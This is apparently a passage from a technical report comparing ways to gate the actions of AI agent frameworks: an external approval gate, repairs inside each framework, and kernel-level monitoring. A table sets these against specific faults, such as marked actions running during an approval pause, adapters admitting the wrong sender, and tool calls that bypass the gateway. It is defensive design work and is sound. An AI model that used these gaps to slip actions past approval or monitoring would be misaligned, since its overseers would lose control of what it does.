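Khan's case for an external gate starts with a framework that runs several branches at once, where an approval request pauses only its own branch. Either the framework must make the other branches wait, or some of their actions will run during the pause, or a component outside the normal schedule must decide when each action may proceed. Khan acknowledges that this component could be part of the framework. The practical reason to put it outside is that an operator who uses several frameworks can install one gate now, instead of waiting for each framework's developers to fix the problem and hoping that later versions don't bring it back.

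This argument is persuasive for approvals, duplicates and cancellation, where the fault is in the framework's own scheduling. It is weaker for an operator who uses only one framework and whose framework developers are willing to fix it. The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks already avoid repeating completed work after a pause, so a framework can solve at least part of the problem internally.

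guardscope addresses a different weakness, which is that any single position misses some actions or lacks the information to judge them. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining tools at different layers, such as a framework's permission system with kernel monitoring. More layers also mean more settings, more false alarms and more components that can break, so a layer is worth adding only if it covers a path the others miss or provides information they lack. A second gateway in front of the same HTTP tools may do neither.

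The table compares these approaches on faults described earlier. The entries for SoundGate and the kernel assume that the action reaches them.

| Fault | Repair at the source | SoundGate | Kernel control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter admits the wrong sender | Corrects it | Can hold the resulting action for approval | Can't recognise it |
| Marked action runs during an approval pause | Needs a change in each framework | Holds it | Doesn't know about the pause |
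| Content filter receives no text | Corrects the text extraction | Doesn't inspect text | Can't read encrypted text |
| Tool call doesn't pass through the gateway | Routes it through the gateway | Applies its rules | Depends on the product's checks |

Only a repair to the adapter deals directly with a wrongly admitted sender, because the adapter receives the platform's evidence of who wrote the message. The `AuthorisedEvent` design can make the adapter pass that evidence through a shared check, but it still relies on the adapter to report the evidence correctly. While waiting for that repair, an operator can limit the damage with a central control, for example by removing the agent's ability to delete files. This restriction applies to everyone, so it blocks the wrongly admitted sender but also colleagues who need that tool.
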